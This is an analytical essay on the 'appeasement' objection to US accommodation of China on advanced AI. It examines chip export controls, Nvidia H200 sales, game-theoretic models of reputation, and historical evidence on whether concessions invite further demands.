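# The appeasement objection to accommodating China on advanced AI

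## What the objection says and which policies it is aimed at

The appeasement objection is an argument against American policies that would accommodate China on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Critics argue that selling China the chips it lacks, letting it catch up or exchanging commitments with its government would strengthen an authoritarian rival and encourage it to ask for more. The name comes from the 1930s, when Britain and France made concessions to Hitler and had to fight him anyway. People who favour some accommodation answer that China may be arming mostly from fear, in which case an American drive for supremacy in AI would make conflict more likely.

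Policymakers in Washington are arguing about this now. In November 2026 President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Shenzhen. The same month he backed the return of Jensen Huang as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and dismissed worries about Chinese espionage. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Embrace of Xi and Huang Stuns China Critics* (2026), described a shocking rebuff to a loose coalition of lawmakers, officials and strategists from both parties who want a "confrontational, Cold War-style approach to Beijing". But the administration tightened its chip rules that month. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s China policy satisfies neither hawks nor doves* (2026) describes Trump as embracing Xi while "choking off his companies".

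### Compute, export controls and the American lead

Training and running advanced AI models takes enormous amounts of compute, which is processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. A company with more compute can train larger models, try out more ideas and serve more customers. Engineers, data, money and electricity also matter, and China has plenty of most of them. David Feith, a former White House technology official, nonetheless testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he expects compute to be the deciding factor (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026).

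The American advantage in AI chips is large. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from its Chinese competitor Huawei, and cites a forecast that the ratio could reach seventeen by 2027. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose figures Feith uses, expects American production in 2026 to be equivalent to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei's to be equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000.

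The United States uses export controls to limit China's access to advanced chip technology. An exporter of a controlled item needs a licence, which the government can refuse. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, the 2022 rule restricts China's access to the most advanced American chips, the software for designing them and the machines for making them. It also covers indirect supply through foreign manufacturers that depend on American technology.

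China gets advanced compute despite the export controls. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of roughly 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the compute in China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which keeps the controlled hardware outside China. A November 2026 rule targets both practices. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, and to ship most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Meanwhile, the administration has itself allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 and the stronger H200, although Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's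 H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that very few H200s had arrived by July 2026.

The gap between the models themselves is much smaller. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, and people in the industry disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Huang said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Matt Pottinger (2026) countered him by citing two people at Chinese AI companies in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, his testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might even be widening. None of these men is neutral. Huang wants to sell chips to China,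 and the heads of Chinese laboratories have a strong incentive to tell their government that they are short of chips.

### What counts as appeasement

Politicians use "appeasement" as an insult. Treisman, a political scientist, defines it in *Rational Appeasement* (2004) as making unilateral concessions to an actual or possible challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. "Unilateral" means that the challenger gives nothing in exchange. Appeasement in this sense need not be foolish, and Treisman argues that a state with several possible enemies and limited resources sometimes does well to appease one of them.

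Other scholars have defined appeasement far more broadly. The historian Paul Kennedy, whom Treisman quotes, used the word to mean settling quarrels by "admitting and satisfying grievances through rational negotiation and compromise", and he saw British foreign policy from 1865 to 1939 as appeasement on a global scale. Stephen Rock defined it as reducing tensions with an adversary by "removing the causes of conflict and disagreement". Treisman objects that Rock's definition requires no concession and makes appeasement nearly synonymous with conciliation, or even with negotiation.

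The force of the objection depends on which definition the critic uses. On Kennedy's definition, a treaty that limits military AI on both sides is appeasement, but so is much ordinary diplomacy, so the label is not much of a criticism. On Treisman's definition, the label keeps some of its force, but the critic has to show that the United States gets nothing in return, which is hard to do for several of the policies under attack. A critic can't call a policy appeasement on Kennedy's definition and then condemn it as if it met Treisman's.

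Accommodation is a wider category than appeasement. A state accommodates a rival when it adjusts its policy to meet some of the rival's interests, with or without something in return. Reciprocal arms control is accommodation in which both sides accept a limit. In a commercial sale, the seller trades goods for money and may not be thinking about war and peace.

Restraint is harder to classify. A state shows restraint when it chooses not to seek or use an advantage that would threaten a rival's survival, because it judges that making a rival fear for its survival would endanger its own security. Treisman distinguishes reactive appeasement, which calms a conflict already under way, from anticipatory appeasement, in which a state deliberately lowers its demands on a more aggressive opponent before any challenge comes. Anticipatory appeasement can look exactly like restraint from outside, but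 the reasons differ. An appeaser asks for less because the other side is belligerent, whereas a restrained state might hold back even from a rival it thinks is peaceful, to avoid frightening it into aggression. Critics who see only that a state is holding back will often be unable to tell which policy it is following.

### Four policies under attack

Chip sales draw the most criticism. Trump said he would let Nvidia export H200s to "approved customers" if the United States received 25% of the profits, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. The final rule excludes military users, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Opponents have not settled on whether to call the sales a gift or a transaction. A group of Democratic senators spoke of "gifting" the chips to Beijing, in a statement quoted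 in Yang's *Senators Oppose Trump’s Greenlight of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025). Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, used both descriptions, calling the reversal on Nvidia sales a "flawed, transactional decision" that could "gift" China's military important gains, according to his office's release, *Reed and Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*.

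Both descriptions are partly right. The sales are trade between buyer and seller, since Chinese companies pay for the chips and the American government takes a share of the proceeds. The arrangement looks more one-sided between the two governments, because the United States relaxes a security rule and none of the published conditions requires China to change any of its policies.

The motive fits Treisman's definition less well. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, people who want to sell say that Nvidia keeps its better chips for American customers and that the controls have already failed. Others hope to make China dependent on American technology. These are arguments about markets and industrial strategy, and a person could hold all of them without thinking about avoiding war. Elizabeth Warren, in *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump’s Clearing the Sale of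 Advanced AI*, suggested that the president might be currying favour with Xi or with Nvidia's chief executive. Only currying favour with Xi would come close to appeasement. Anne Applebaum's *What Happens to the Microchips Sold to China?* (2026) is thoroughly hostile to the sales and treats them as a matter of conflicts of interest and possible corruption.

A better candidate for the appeasement label from the same period has attracted less attention. In 2025 the Commerce Department wrote a rule that would have automatically extended its restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by a blacklisted one. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. If Washington got nothing in return, it made a unilateral concession to avoid a fight, though the fight was over trade.

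Accepting parity means that the United States stops trying to keep China behind. It could let its controls lapse, or decline to start the kind of Manhattan Project-style crash programme that a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024. Either step would be unilateral unless China gave something in return. Whether it would be a concession depends on the baseline. Declining to race gives something up compared with a future in which America pulls far ahead, but it gives China nothing compared with today's balance of power. "Appeasement", at least of the anticipatory kind, is a fair description if the purpose is to avoid conflict with a China that Washington regards as belligerent, but "restraint" is fairer if the purpose is to avoid alarming a China that would otherwise not act aggressively.

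A government might also pledge not to attack the other's AI programme, for instance by sabotaging its data centres, and not to use a lead in AI to disarm or overthrow the other government. Such proposals stem from the fear of a pre-emptive attack. Mateusz, who wrote an analysis of the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that China might strike first if it expected the United States to be close to building a system that would let it dominate everyone else. A one-sided American pledge would meet Treisman's definition, since it would be unilateral and meant to prevent a war. A mutual pledge would be a non-aggression pact. Neither pledge would transfer any chips, and a government could quickly break either one, which limits the harm a pledge could do but also how much anyone should trust it.

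Limits that both sides agree to are the clearest case of reciprocity. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they had agreed two months earlier to open a channel on AI safety. Neither step is appeasement in Treisman's sense, because each side undertakes the same thing. More ambitious limits raise a difficulty. Suppose both countries agreed to build nothing more capable than today's best American model. The United States would have to stop at once, while China could keep advancing until it matched that model. The limit would apply equally to both countries, but in practice it would produce parity. A critic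 may reasonably call this a bad bargain, but that is an objection to the terms, and it needs an argument about what each side gives up.

### The objection in premises

With the targets separated, the argument itself looks like this:

1. Aims. Beijing's aims are expansive: it wants more than its own security requires.
2. Weakness. Beijing reads concessions as weakness and answers them with further demands.
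3. Power. What the United States concedes on AI adds to China's power, and the United States cannot take it back.
4. History. The 1930s show where concessions to such a state lead.
5. Conclusion. The United States should therefore hold or widen its lead in AI.

Premise 1 describes what political scientists call a greedy state, which wants more than security requires and will expand if it can do so without losing too much. A security-seeking state, by contrast, wants to keep what it has and arms mainly from fear. Premise 2 concerns a state's reputation for resolve, meaning others' belief that it will accept losses rather than give way. The idea that yielding destroys such a reputation is very old, and Treisman finds it in Thucydides and Machiavelli.

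The conclusion covers two different recommendations. Holding a lead could mean keeping and enforcing the present controls. Widening it could mean aiming for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. Even if every premise is true, the second recommendation needs more support than the first. Mateusz lists the additional conditions: such an advantage has to be possible, it has to be good for the United States to have it, the country has to be able to reach it soon enough to justify the investment, and trying has to remain the best bet after China reacts. He observes that advocates of racing usually argue for the last of these and assume the rest.

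### Who argues for it

Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, explicitly accuses President Joe Biden's officials of appeasement. His article *The New Appeasers*, published in The Dispatch in November 2023, just before Biden met Xi in San Francisco, opens with Neville Chamberlain stepping off the plane from Munich. Herman argues that Biden's officials repeat Chamberlain's mistake of assuming that every quarrel between nations comes from a misunderstanding that compromise could resolve. In his view, they hope concessions will satisfy the dictator, but concessions make him want more. "American weakness and appeasement makes war more, not less, likely", he writes. As evidence of Beijing's aims, he cites its pressure on Taiwan, its clashes with the Philippines and its spending on infrastructure across the global South.

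Herman's essay covers aims, weakness and history, but it never mentions AI or chips, and the concessions it describes are surprisingly minor. His main examples are a treasury secretary's polite visit to Beijing, her promise to keep national-security criticism narrow, and the summit itself. A reader can dislike all of these without thinking that they transferred any power to China. Someone has to add premise 3 to make his argument apply to AI.

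Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 to imagine selling China the quiet propulsion systems of American nuclear submarines, or a prototype fighter to take apart and copy. Selling H200s, he said, was a step toward the same outcomes. He argued that China has the engineers, the data and the power stations, so its lack of advanced chips is "the central bottleneck", which America was about to relieve. To counter the view that sales would keep China dependent, he quoted Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor association, who had just said that the purpose of importing technology was to catch up, and that catching up would lead in time to running alongside "or even taking the lead".

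Pottinger holds a version of premise 1, since he describes a contest between the United States with its allies and "an axis of totalitarian regimes". He comes closest to the charge of appeasement when he attacks those who think China's rise in AI is unstoppable and that America should accept its own decline, a position he calls "defeatism masquerading as 'realism'". But he doesn't use the word "appeasement" in his testimony, and he doesn't assert premise 2. He worries about what China would do with the chips and never argues that Beijing would take the sale as a sign of American weakness.

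Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument. At Davos in January 2026, he said of the H200 decision, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He repeated the comparison that month in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says that it makes no sense to sell the Chinese Communist Party the tools to build a totalitarian state with AI and "possibly conquer us militarily". He likens boasting that such sales spread American technology to selling North Korea the weapons and taking pride that Boeing made the missile casings.

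In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to become the main source of any nation's military and economic power. A country even three years behind might then resemble "an army of medieval swordsmen" facing Marines of the Second World War. He therefore argues that democracies should share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

Amodei's nuclear comparison shows how much he thinks is at stake, but not whether he is right. Unlike a warhead, an H200 chip has civilian uses, such as running a shopping assistant, as well as helping to design weapons. He and his opponents disagree about how much dangerous power a given number of chips would provide. His company, Anthropic, also competes with Chinese AI companies, though this doesn't make his argument wrong. Mowshowitz agrees with him about export controls but doubts that an aggressively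 adversarial framing will lead to good outcomes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, did as much as anyone to spread the stronger conclusion. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", which Mateusz takes to be Bostrom's idea in other words. Mateusz thinks Aschenbrenner and Amodei together made the case for racing prominent in 2024. The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project came later.

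Members of both parties in Congress make the argument. The Democratic senators who spoke of gifting chips said that the sale "would squander America's primary advantage in the AI race". Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told its January hearing that America's advantage "did not happen by accident" and that Xi "hates how badly" the Chinese Communist Party needs American chips. Bloomberg's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that a week later the committee approved a bill that would let Congress review exports of advanced AI chips much as it reviews arms sales, and would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. Feith, who supports legislation of this kind,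 compared the sales to selling rockets to the Soviet Union, which he told the Senate America would not have done.

The people who argue most carefully about AI rely mainly on premise 3 and partly on premise 1, while Herman, who uses the word "appeasement", relies on arguments about weakness and history. Anyone who calls the chip sales appeasement is combining two arguments that have mostly been made by different people. Both may be sound, but evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

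### Which premises can stand alone

Premise 4 is the least independent. China today must resemble 1930s Germany in the relevant respects for the analogy to support the claim that Beijing's aims are expansive or that concessions will feed them. Premise 4 would be irrelevant to someone who rejected the first two premises on other grounds.

Premise 2 is stronger than it looks. Treisman notes that the usual case against appeasement is strongest when there are many potential challengers, because giving way to one may encourage the others. So even if China wanted only a few definite things, and would presumably stop making demands once it had them, Washington could still have reason to worry about what Moscow or Pyongyang would conclude from a concession to Beijing.

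Premise 1 can be true and still matter little for a particular policy. A greedy China gains almost nothing from a safety channel or from a mutual promise to keep humans involved in military decisions.

Premise 3 can hold without premise 1. The think tank American Compass argues in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* that China already has the motive to close the gap in compute, and that the United States provides the means by selling it chips or chipmaking equipment. A state that seeks only security would have the same motive. Chips that a fearful government buys for its own protection still improve its weapons, and a later government with larger ambitions would inherit whatever it had built. Washington also can't be sure which sort of government it is dealing with. Treisman describes a model by Robert Powell in which a declining state faces a challenger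 whose aims are unclear. By conceding, the state gains time to find out what the challenger wants but gives up part of its strategic advantage. The more power each concession transfers, the more advantage the state gives up to learn this. Amodei also fears that AI would let an autocracy repress its own people more deeply, and perhaps permanently, whatever its foreign policy.

Taken alone, though, premise 3 supports a narrower conclusion than critics usually draw. It is a reason to withhold things that would be dangerous in the wrong hands and impossible to recover, but not to refuse a limit that binds both sides equally and transfers no technology. It also doesn't show that America should try to extend its lead, because if China is merely afraid, it might respond in ways that leave both countries less safe. Amodei himself separates some of these questions. He would deny China every advanced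 chip, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also asks for an international taboo against the worst abuses of powerful AI.

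## Do concessions invite further demands?

According to premise 2, Beijing would take an American concession as a sign of weakness and ask for more. Pericles made the same argument to the Athenians when Sparta sent them an ultimatum: "If you give in, you will immediately be confronted with some greater demand." Game theorists have since worked out the conditions under which he would be right, and political scientists have looked for historical evidence that states which back down suffer for it.

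### The chain-store argument

The standard model began with a puzzle that the economist Reinhard Selten posed in 1978. A chain store has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open, and the chain decides whether to respond with a price war. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the town would, but it might deter competitors elsewhere. Selten showed that the threat fails if everyone knows the chain's costs. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share the market. The competitor in the second-to-last town can work this out, so it knows the chain would gain nothing by fighting there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every competitor opens and the chain never fights.

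Real firms do fight, and Kreps and Wilson (1982) explained why by assuming that competitors are slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. If a few chains prefer a price war to giving in, a competitor can't be sure which kind it faces, so an ordinary chain can fight early to pass for one of them. Giving in would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage other competitors to enter. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar solution the same year.

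Treisman restates the argument in terms of states. A central state faces two challengers in turn. Each can hand over what the centre demands, worth t, or refuse. If one refuses, the centre either gives way and gets nothing, or fights, in which case each side loses k. A strong centre that fights takes t by force, while a weak one takes nothing. Only the centre knows which kind it is, and the challengers start with a shared estimate of the probability that it is strong.

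Suppose t is 3 and k is 2. A strong centre fights the second and last challenger because it gains 3 − 2 = 1. A weak centre gives way because it would lose 2 by fighting and gain nothing. If a weak centre gives way to the first challenger, it reveals its weakness, the second challenger refuses to pay too, and the centre ends with 0. If it bluffs by fighting the first challenger, it loses 2, but if the fight persuades the second challenger to pay, it collects 3 and ends 1 ahead.

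The second challenger knows that both kinds of centre would have fought, so it learned nothing from the fight, and its estimate of the probability that the centre is strong, p, doesn't change. If it refuses, it loses 5 against a strong centre (the 3 it would lose anyway plus 2 from the fight) and nothing against a weak one, so its expected loss is 5p. If it pays, it loses 3. It therefore pays if p is at least 0.6, or t/(t + k) in general. But if p is that high, the first challenger would also pay, and there would be no fight.

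If the estimate is lower, a weak centre can bluff only some of the time. At an estimate of 0.5, it fights two times in three. Because a weak centre sometimes gives in, a challenger who sees a fight learns something from it and raises its estimate to exactly 0.6.

So premise 2 can hold even if the rival is rational and not unusually aggressive, but only if the rival is unsure how much the other side will tolerate and each round is similar enough to the last for the rival to learn from it.

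### When a fight invites the next challenge

Opponents of appeasement often cite Machiavelli, who warned that a ruler who yields to a threat will face more extortion. Treisman points out that Machiavelli's next paragraph limits this warning to rulers with one enemy and advises a ruler with several to give some possessions to one of them.

Treisman builds this condition into the chain-store model by supposing that fighting uses up strength. A strong centre that has already fought once takes only t/a in a second fight, where a is greater than 1. If t is still 3, k is still 2 and a is 2, a strong centre that fought the first challenger could take only 1.5 from the second, at a cost of 2, so it wouldn't fight again. The second challenger can see this and refuses to pay, even though the centre has just shown itself to be tough.

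If the centre had given way at first, it would still have its full strength, and the second challenger would pay if it put the chance of a strong centre at 0.6 or more. A strong centre earns 3 in total by giving way and 1 by fighting. Because strong centres also give way, nobody can infer weakness from the concession.

The reversal happens only if fighting is draining enough. With these numbers, a fight can still deter when a is below 1.5, though the estimate required rises from 0.6 towards 0.75 as a increases. When a is above 1.5, no reputation is good enough to deter.

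Treisman illustrates the model with two empires. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened to resist Britain by force in a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. The *Saturday Review* warned that "perpetual surrender only means further demands", but Britain accepted arbitration, and within a few years also gave way to the United States over a Central American canal and the Alaskan border. Britain faced more dangerous rivals in France and Russia, and from 1899 it was fighting a war in South Africa that tied down 300,000 troops at its height. France did not take the retreat over Venezuela as a sign that Britain would yield to it too. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down.

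Philip IV's Spain did the opposite. The president of its Council of Finance wrote in 1625 that "the lack of money is serious, but it is more important to preserve reputation". Spain intervened in Bohemia and Italy and went back to war with the Dutch. Its funding for the army in the Netherlands dropped from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch responded by capturing its treasure fleet and part of Brazil. By 1640 Catalonia and Portugal were in revolt.

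Treisman rightly offers these cases as illustrations rather than tests. Plague, drought and economic depression also hurt Spain. The Americans of the 1890s wanted a few specific things in their own hemisphere, so British concessions might not have invited further demands even if Britain had had troops to spare.

### Does backing down damage a reputation?

The model can't show whether real leaders learn from a rival's retreats. Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. Drawing on social psychology, he argued that leaders attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances and its firmness to character, so a state that backs down does not look weak to its adversaries.

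*The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) examines German decisions in the 1930s, the period that critics of appeasement cite most. It argues that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, and that it mattered little to them whether Britain and France had kept earlier commitments. This counts against premise 2 but somewhat supports premise 3. If credibility comes from present strength, a critic of chip sales should worry less about how Beijing interprets the sale and more about what the chips can do.

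Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, defend the older view that backing down invites new challenges. They cite a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. Their evidence is their 2015 statistical study of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. A state that yielded without using force was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge the next year as a state that had not yielded for a decade. Part of the gap arose because some countries get into more disputes of every kind, but the risk was still more than double after they adjusted for this. Military victory had the opposite effect, as states without one in the previous ten years were 50% more likely to face a challenge than states that had won one the year before.

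They also explain why political scientists like Press, who look for the effect in the records of past crises, might miss it. Leaders learn from a rival's conduct before a crisis, and by the time the crisis comes, the lesson is part of their general view of what the rival cares about. Before Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over a colony and not fight. This is the inference that premise 2 predicts, though it turned out to be wrong, and the records from after the invasion contain little trace of it.

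*The Credibility Myth Revisited* objects that the study does not measure reputation. In a longer reply in War on the Rocks, the same critic separates the broad claim that past behaviour matters from the narrower claim that failing to act on one threat makes the next threat ineffective. People who said that Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine because America had failed to bomb Syria were relying on the narrower claim. The objection about measurement is partly right. The dataset records what happened to states that yielded, but not what anyone believed about them, and a state may attract new challenges because whatever made it yield before is still there. But the study controlled for military capability, and its result held when each pair of countries was compared with itself over time, so such lasting causes can't easily explain the whole effect.

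Experiments can measure beliefs directly, though the stakes are imaginary. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, by Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, reports two experiments, one about an abstract conflict between countries A and B and one about a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran. Respondents judged a country to be much more resolute if it had stood firm before than if it had backed down, even if a different leader had been in charge. The effect was about 50% larger when the same leader was still in office.

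Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, varied several features of a country at once and found that citizens judged its resolve by its capabilities, stakes and signals as well as its past actions. Both the citizens and a group of elite decision makers thought democracies were less resolved than autocracies.

In Tingley and Walter's *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011), students played the chain-store game for money. Each defender faced four or eight entrants in turn. A weak defender earned 300 points if an entrant stayed out, 160 for giving way to a challenge and 70 for fighting it. Entrants who had seen a defender give way were significantly more likely to challenge. But the players did not follow the theory closely. In the four-entrant game, over 80% of first entrants challenged, compared with the roughly 36% the model predicted,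 and most weak defenders gave way to them. Defenders then kept fighting late in the game, when few entrants remained to deter. Tingley and Walter warn that students in a laboratory may not behave like heads of state.

Political scientist Joshua Schwartz thinks both camps miss a way that firmness can backfire. In *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's account of his research, he argues that a costly war fought for reputation can leave the public and its leaders weary, as Vietnam did, and so make the country look less willing to fight next time. Chip controls cause no American casualties, so they should produce less weariness, though a trade war that raised prices at home might produce some.

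Past conduct does seem to count, alongside power and interests, and Mercer's broad conclusion has not held up well. But the evidence doesn't show that every concession sets off a collapse, and people may find that idea more obvious than they should. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue from four studies that people intuitively favour the deterrence model, in which firmness keeps the peace, but tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully. The intuition may be correct, but its strength isn't much evidence that it is.

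### What it costs to fight over AI

When the model is applied to AI, Washington takes the place of the centre. It "fights" when it denies China chips or refuses a limit that Beijing wants. Fighting reduces Nvidia's sales and causes friction with allies whose companies do business with China. It also brings Chinese retaliation, most obviously through limits on rare earth exports. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which go into the magnets in motors, missiles and aircraft.

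Treisman's case for appeasement applies when fighting leaves the centre less able to meet the next challenge. Losing chip sales hardly weakens the United States in this way, because when chips are scarce, one that Nvidia doesn't sell to a Chinese company can go to an American one. The United States may even end up stronger for having refused. Treisman allows for fights that strengthen the centre, and says that appeasement is never an equilibrium in such cases. But the United States would need rare earths and allies in a war over Taiwan, so holding firm on chips could weaken deterrence there if it led to a long shortage of missile parts or a quarrel with Japan. Whether Washington should give way to conserve its strength therefore depends a good deal on how quickly it could find other suppliers of rare earths.

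Treisman's model also assumes that when the centre gives way, it loses one payment and the next challenger is no stronger than before. Chip sales might break that assumption by making the next challenge harder to resist, which is the worry behind premise 3. Treisman accepts that giving way is never rational if it lets the challenger destroy the centre in a single round, and a concession that gave China a decisive strategic advantage would come close to that. His argument better supports a modest concession that transfers no capability, such as a one-sided pledge not to sabotage Chinese data centres.

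### From AI to Taiwan

Many critics worry less about AI itself than about what Beijing would infer about Taiwan from a concession. Data on militarised disputes offer some evidence on whether states draw such inferences across issues. A state that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year as one that had not done so for ten years. Yielding in other kinds of dispute had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Yielding was also followed by more challenges from states other than the one that had won the concession, though excluding that state reduced the extra risk from over 100% to about 60%. Moscow and Pyongyang may well take note of a concession on chips, then, but a decision about chips is very different from one about Taiwan. The data also cover only militarised disputes, and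 the dispute over the H200 chip involved no threat of force.

Treisman's model supports the same caution, because what a state reveals by giving way depends on the stakes and on what it would have to sacrifice by resisting. If America appeased a nuclear-armed North Korea, he argues, that would not show it was unwilling to fight a country without nuclear weapons. A critic can use the same reasoning to argue that defending Taiwan would require a far greater sacrifice than withholding chips, so if Washington won't make the smaller sacrifice for a technology its own strategists call decisive, there is little reason to expect it to make the larger one.

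That argument is good if Washington knew it was giving something up to avoid a fight. But people who favoured the H200 sales said that selling was good for American business and kept China dependent. A sale made on those grounds shows Beijing how this president weighs profit against security, but reveals little about his resolve. Beijing might also conclude that he cares less than it thought about who has advanced chips, and so has less reason to defend Taiwan, which makes most of them. It would learn more about his resolve from the 2025 rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, which the administration shelved after a threat of retaliation. Even so, Renshon and colleagues find that observers attribute a reputation more to the leader when the leader has more influence over policy. Some of what Beijing learns from a president who decides such things personally would therefore no longer apply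 once he leaves office.

Observers have interpreted past American withdrawals differently. After a bomb killed American marines in Beirut in 1983 and the United States pulled out of Lebanon, Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about American resolve, according to work by Robert Jervis that Treisman cites. Osama bin Laden, however, later called the withdrawal a sign of softness. When Kabul fell in 2021, Chinese state media warned Taiwan that in a war the "US military won't come to help", as quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021). A government trying to demoralise Taiwan would publish this whether or not it believed it. In survey experiments about the same withdrawal, South Korean and Chinese respondents did not lose faith in American commitments in East Asia, and they grew more confident when told that leaving would let Washington concentrate its forces.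 Treisman's model would predict this. But Chinese leaders may not react as the public does, and selling chips, unlike withdrawing, does not free troops for use elsewhere.

### Rivals who meet again

The critic's best answer to the sceptics is that the United States and China will be bargaining over chips and models for decades. The objection therefore requires only that a concession on chips invite another demand about chips, not one about Taiwan. Milgrom and Roberts argued that a reputation is more valuable the more often its owner can use it. In the dispute data, too, the effect of backing down was strongest when the same opponent could issue another challenge.

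Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Bolton, Ockenfels and Ebeling (2011), in *Information value and externalities in reputation building*, compared defenders who faced one long-term opponent with defenders who faced a series of strangers. In theory the two should fare alike, but the long-term opponents challenged significantly more. According to the working-paper version, a stranger who tests a defender bears the consequences, but only later opponents can use what the test reveals, while a long-term rival can use it in the next round. On this reasoning, Beijing has more cause to probe Washington than an adversary that faced it only once.

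But Beijing has already watched years of export controls, exemptions and reversals, so one more decision should change its estimate of American resolve less than it would change a newcomer's. People also don't respond to the prospect of future challenges as consistently as the theory assumes. In Tingley and Walter's experiment, defenders who faced eight entrants were more likely to give way to the first one than defenders who faced four, even though they had more reason to fight.

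China also has a reputation to protect. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) uses the same logic to explain why powerful states' threats against weaker ones often fail. The weaker state fears that yielding will invite more demands, and the stronger one underestimates this fear and offers too little to offset it. American officials who believe premise 2 about Washington should expect Chinese officials to believe it about Beijing, and to resist pressure over chips partly for that reason.

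The argument from repeated meetings is strongest against concessions made under a threat that Beijing can easily repeat. After seeing Washington shelve one rule to avoid retaliation, Beijing has reason to threaten retaliation over the next one. The argument is much weaker against a mutual limit on AI, in which neither government yields to a threat and each can stop complying if it catches the other cheating.

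## Would conceding on AI give away power that cannot be regained?

Premise 3 is about concessions that strengthen the challenger, which Treisman's model leaves out. The political scientist James Fearon modeled bargaining over sources of power in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In his model, two states divide territory under the threat of war, and land gained in one round strengthens a state's army in the next.

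### Bargaining over power

One state, the demander, holds a share x of the territory, between 0 and 1. Each round it demands a new share, and the other state, the defender, either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory permanently. The demander's chance of winning, p(x), depends on the share it held before its latest demand, because it hasn't yet had time to turn the new land into military strength. War reduces the defender's payoff by c. Both states value a gain in the next round at δ times the same gain now, so a δ close to 1 describes a patient state.

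The defender accepts a demand if accepting is at least as good as fighting at once. The demander knows this and asks for the largest share the defender will put up with. If the defender is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, that share solves this equation:

[1 − p(old x)] / (1 − δ) − c = (1 − new x) + δ × {[1 − p(new x)] / (1 − δ) − c}

The left side is what the defender can expect from fighting now. The right side is what the defender keeps this round, plus the discounted value of fighting next round at the new odds.

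Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 0.5 and the two states start with half the territory each. Holding all of it for ever is worth 10 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Over the middle range, let p(x) = 0.5 + s(x − 0.5), where the slope s measures how strongly a change in share affects the odds of winning. At an even split, each state is equally likely to win, so the defender expects 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 from a war. Keeping half the territory in peace is worth 5, and the demander can exploit the difference.

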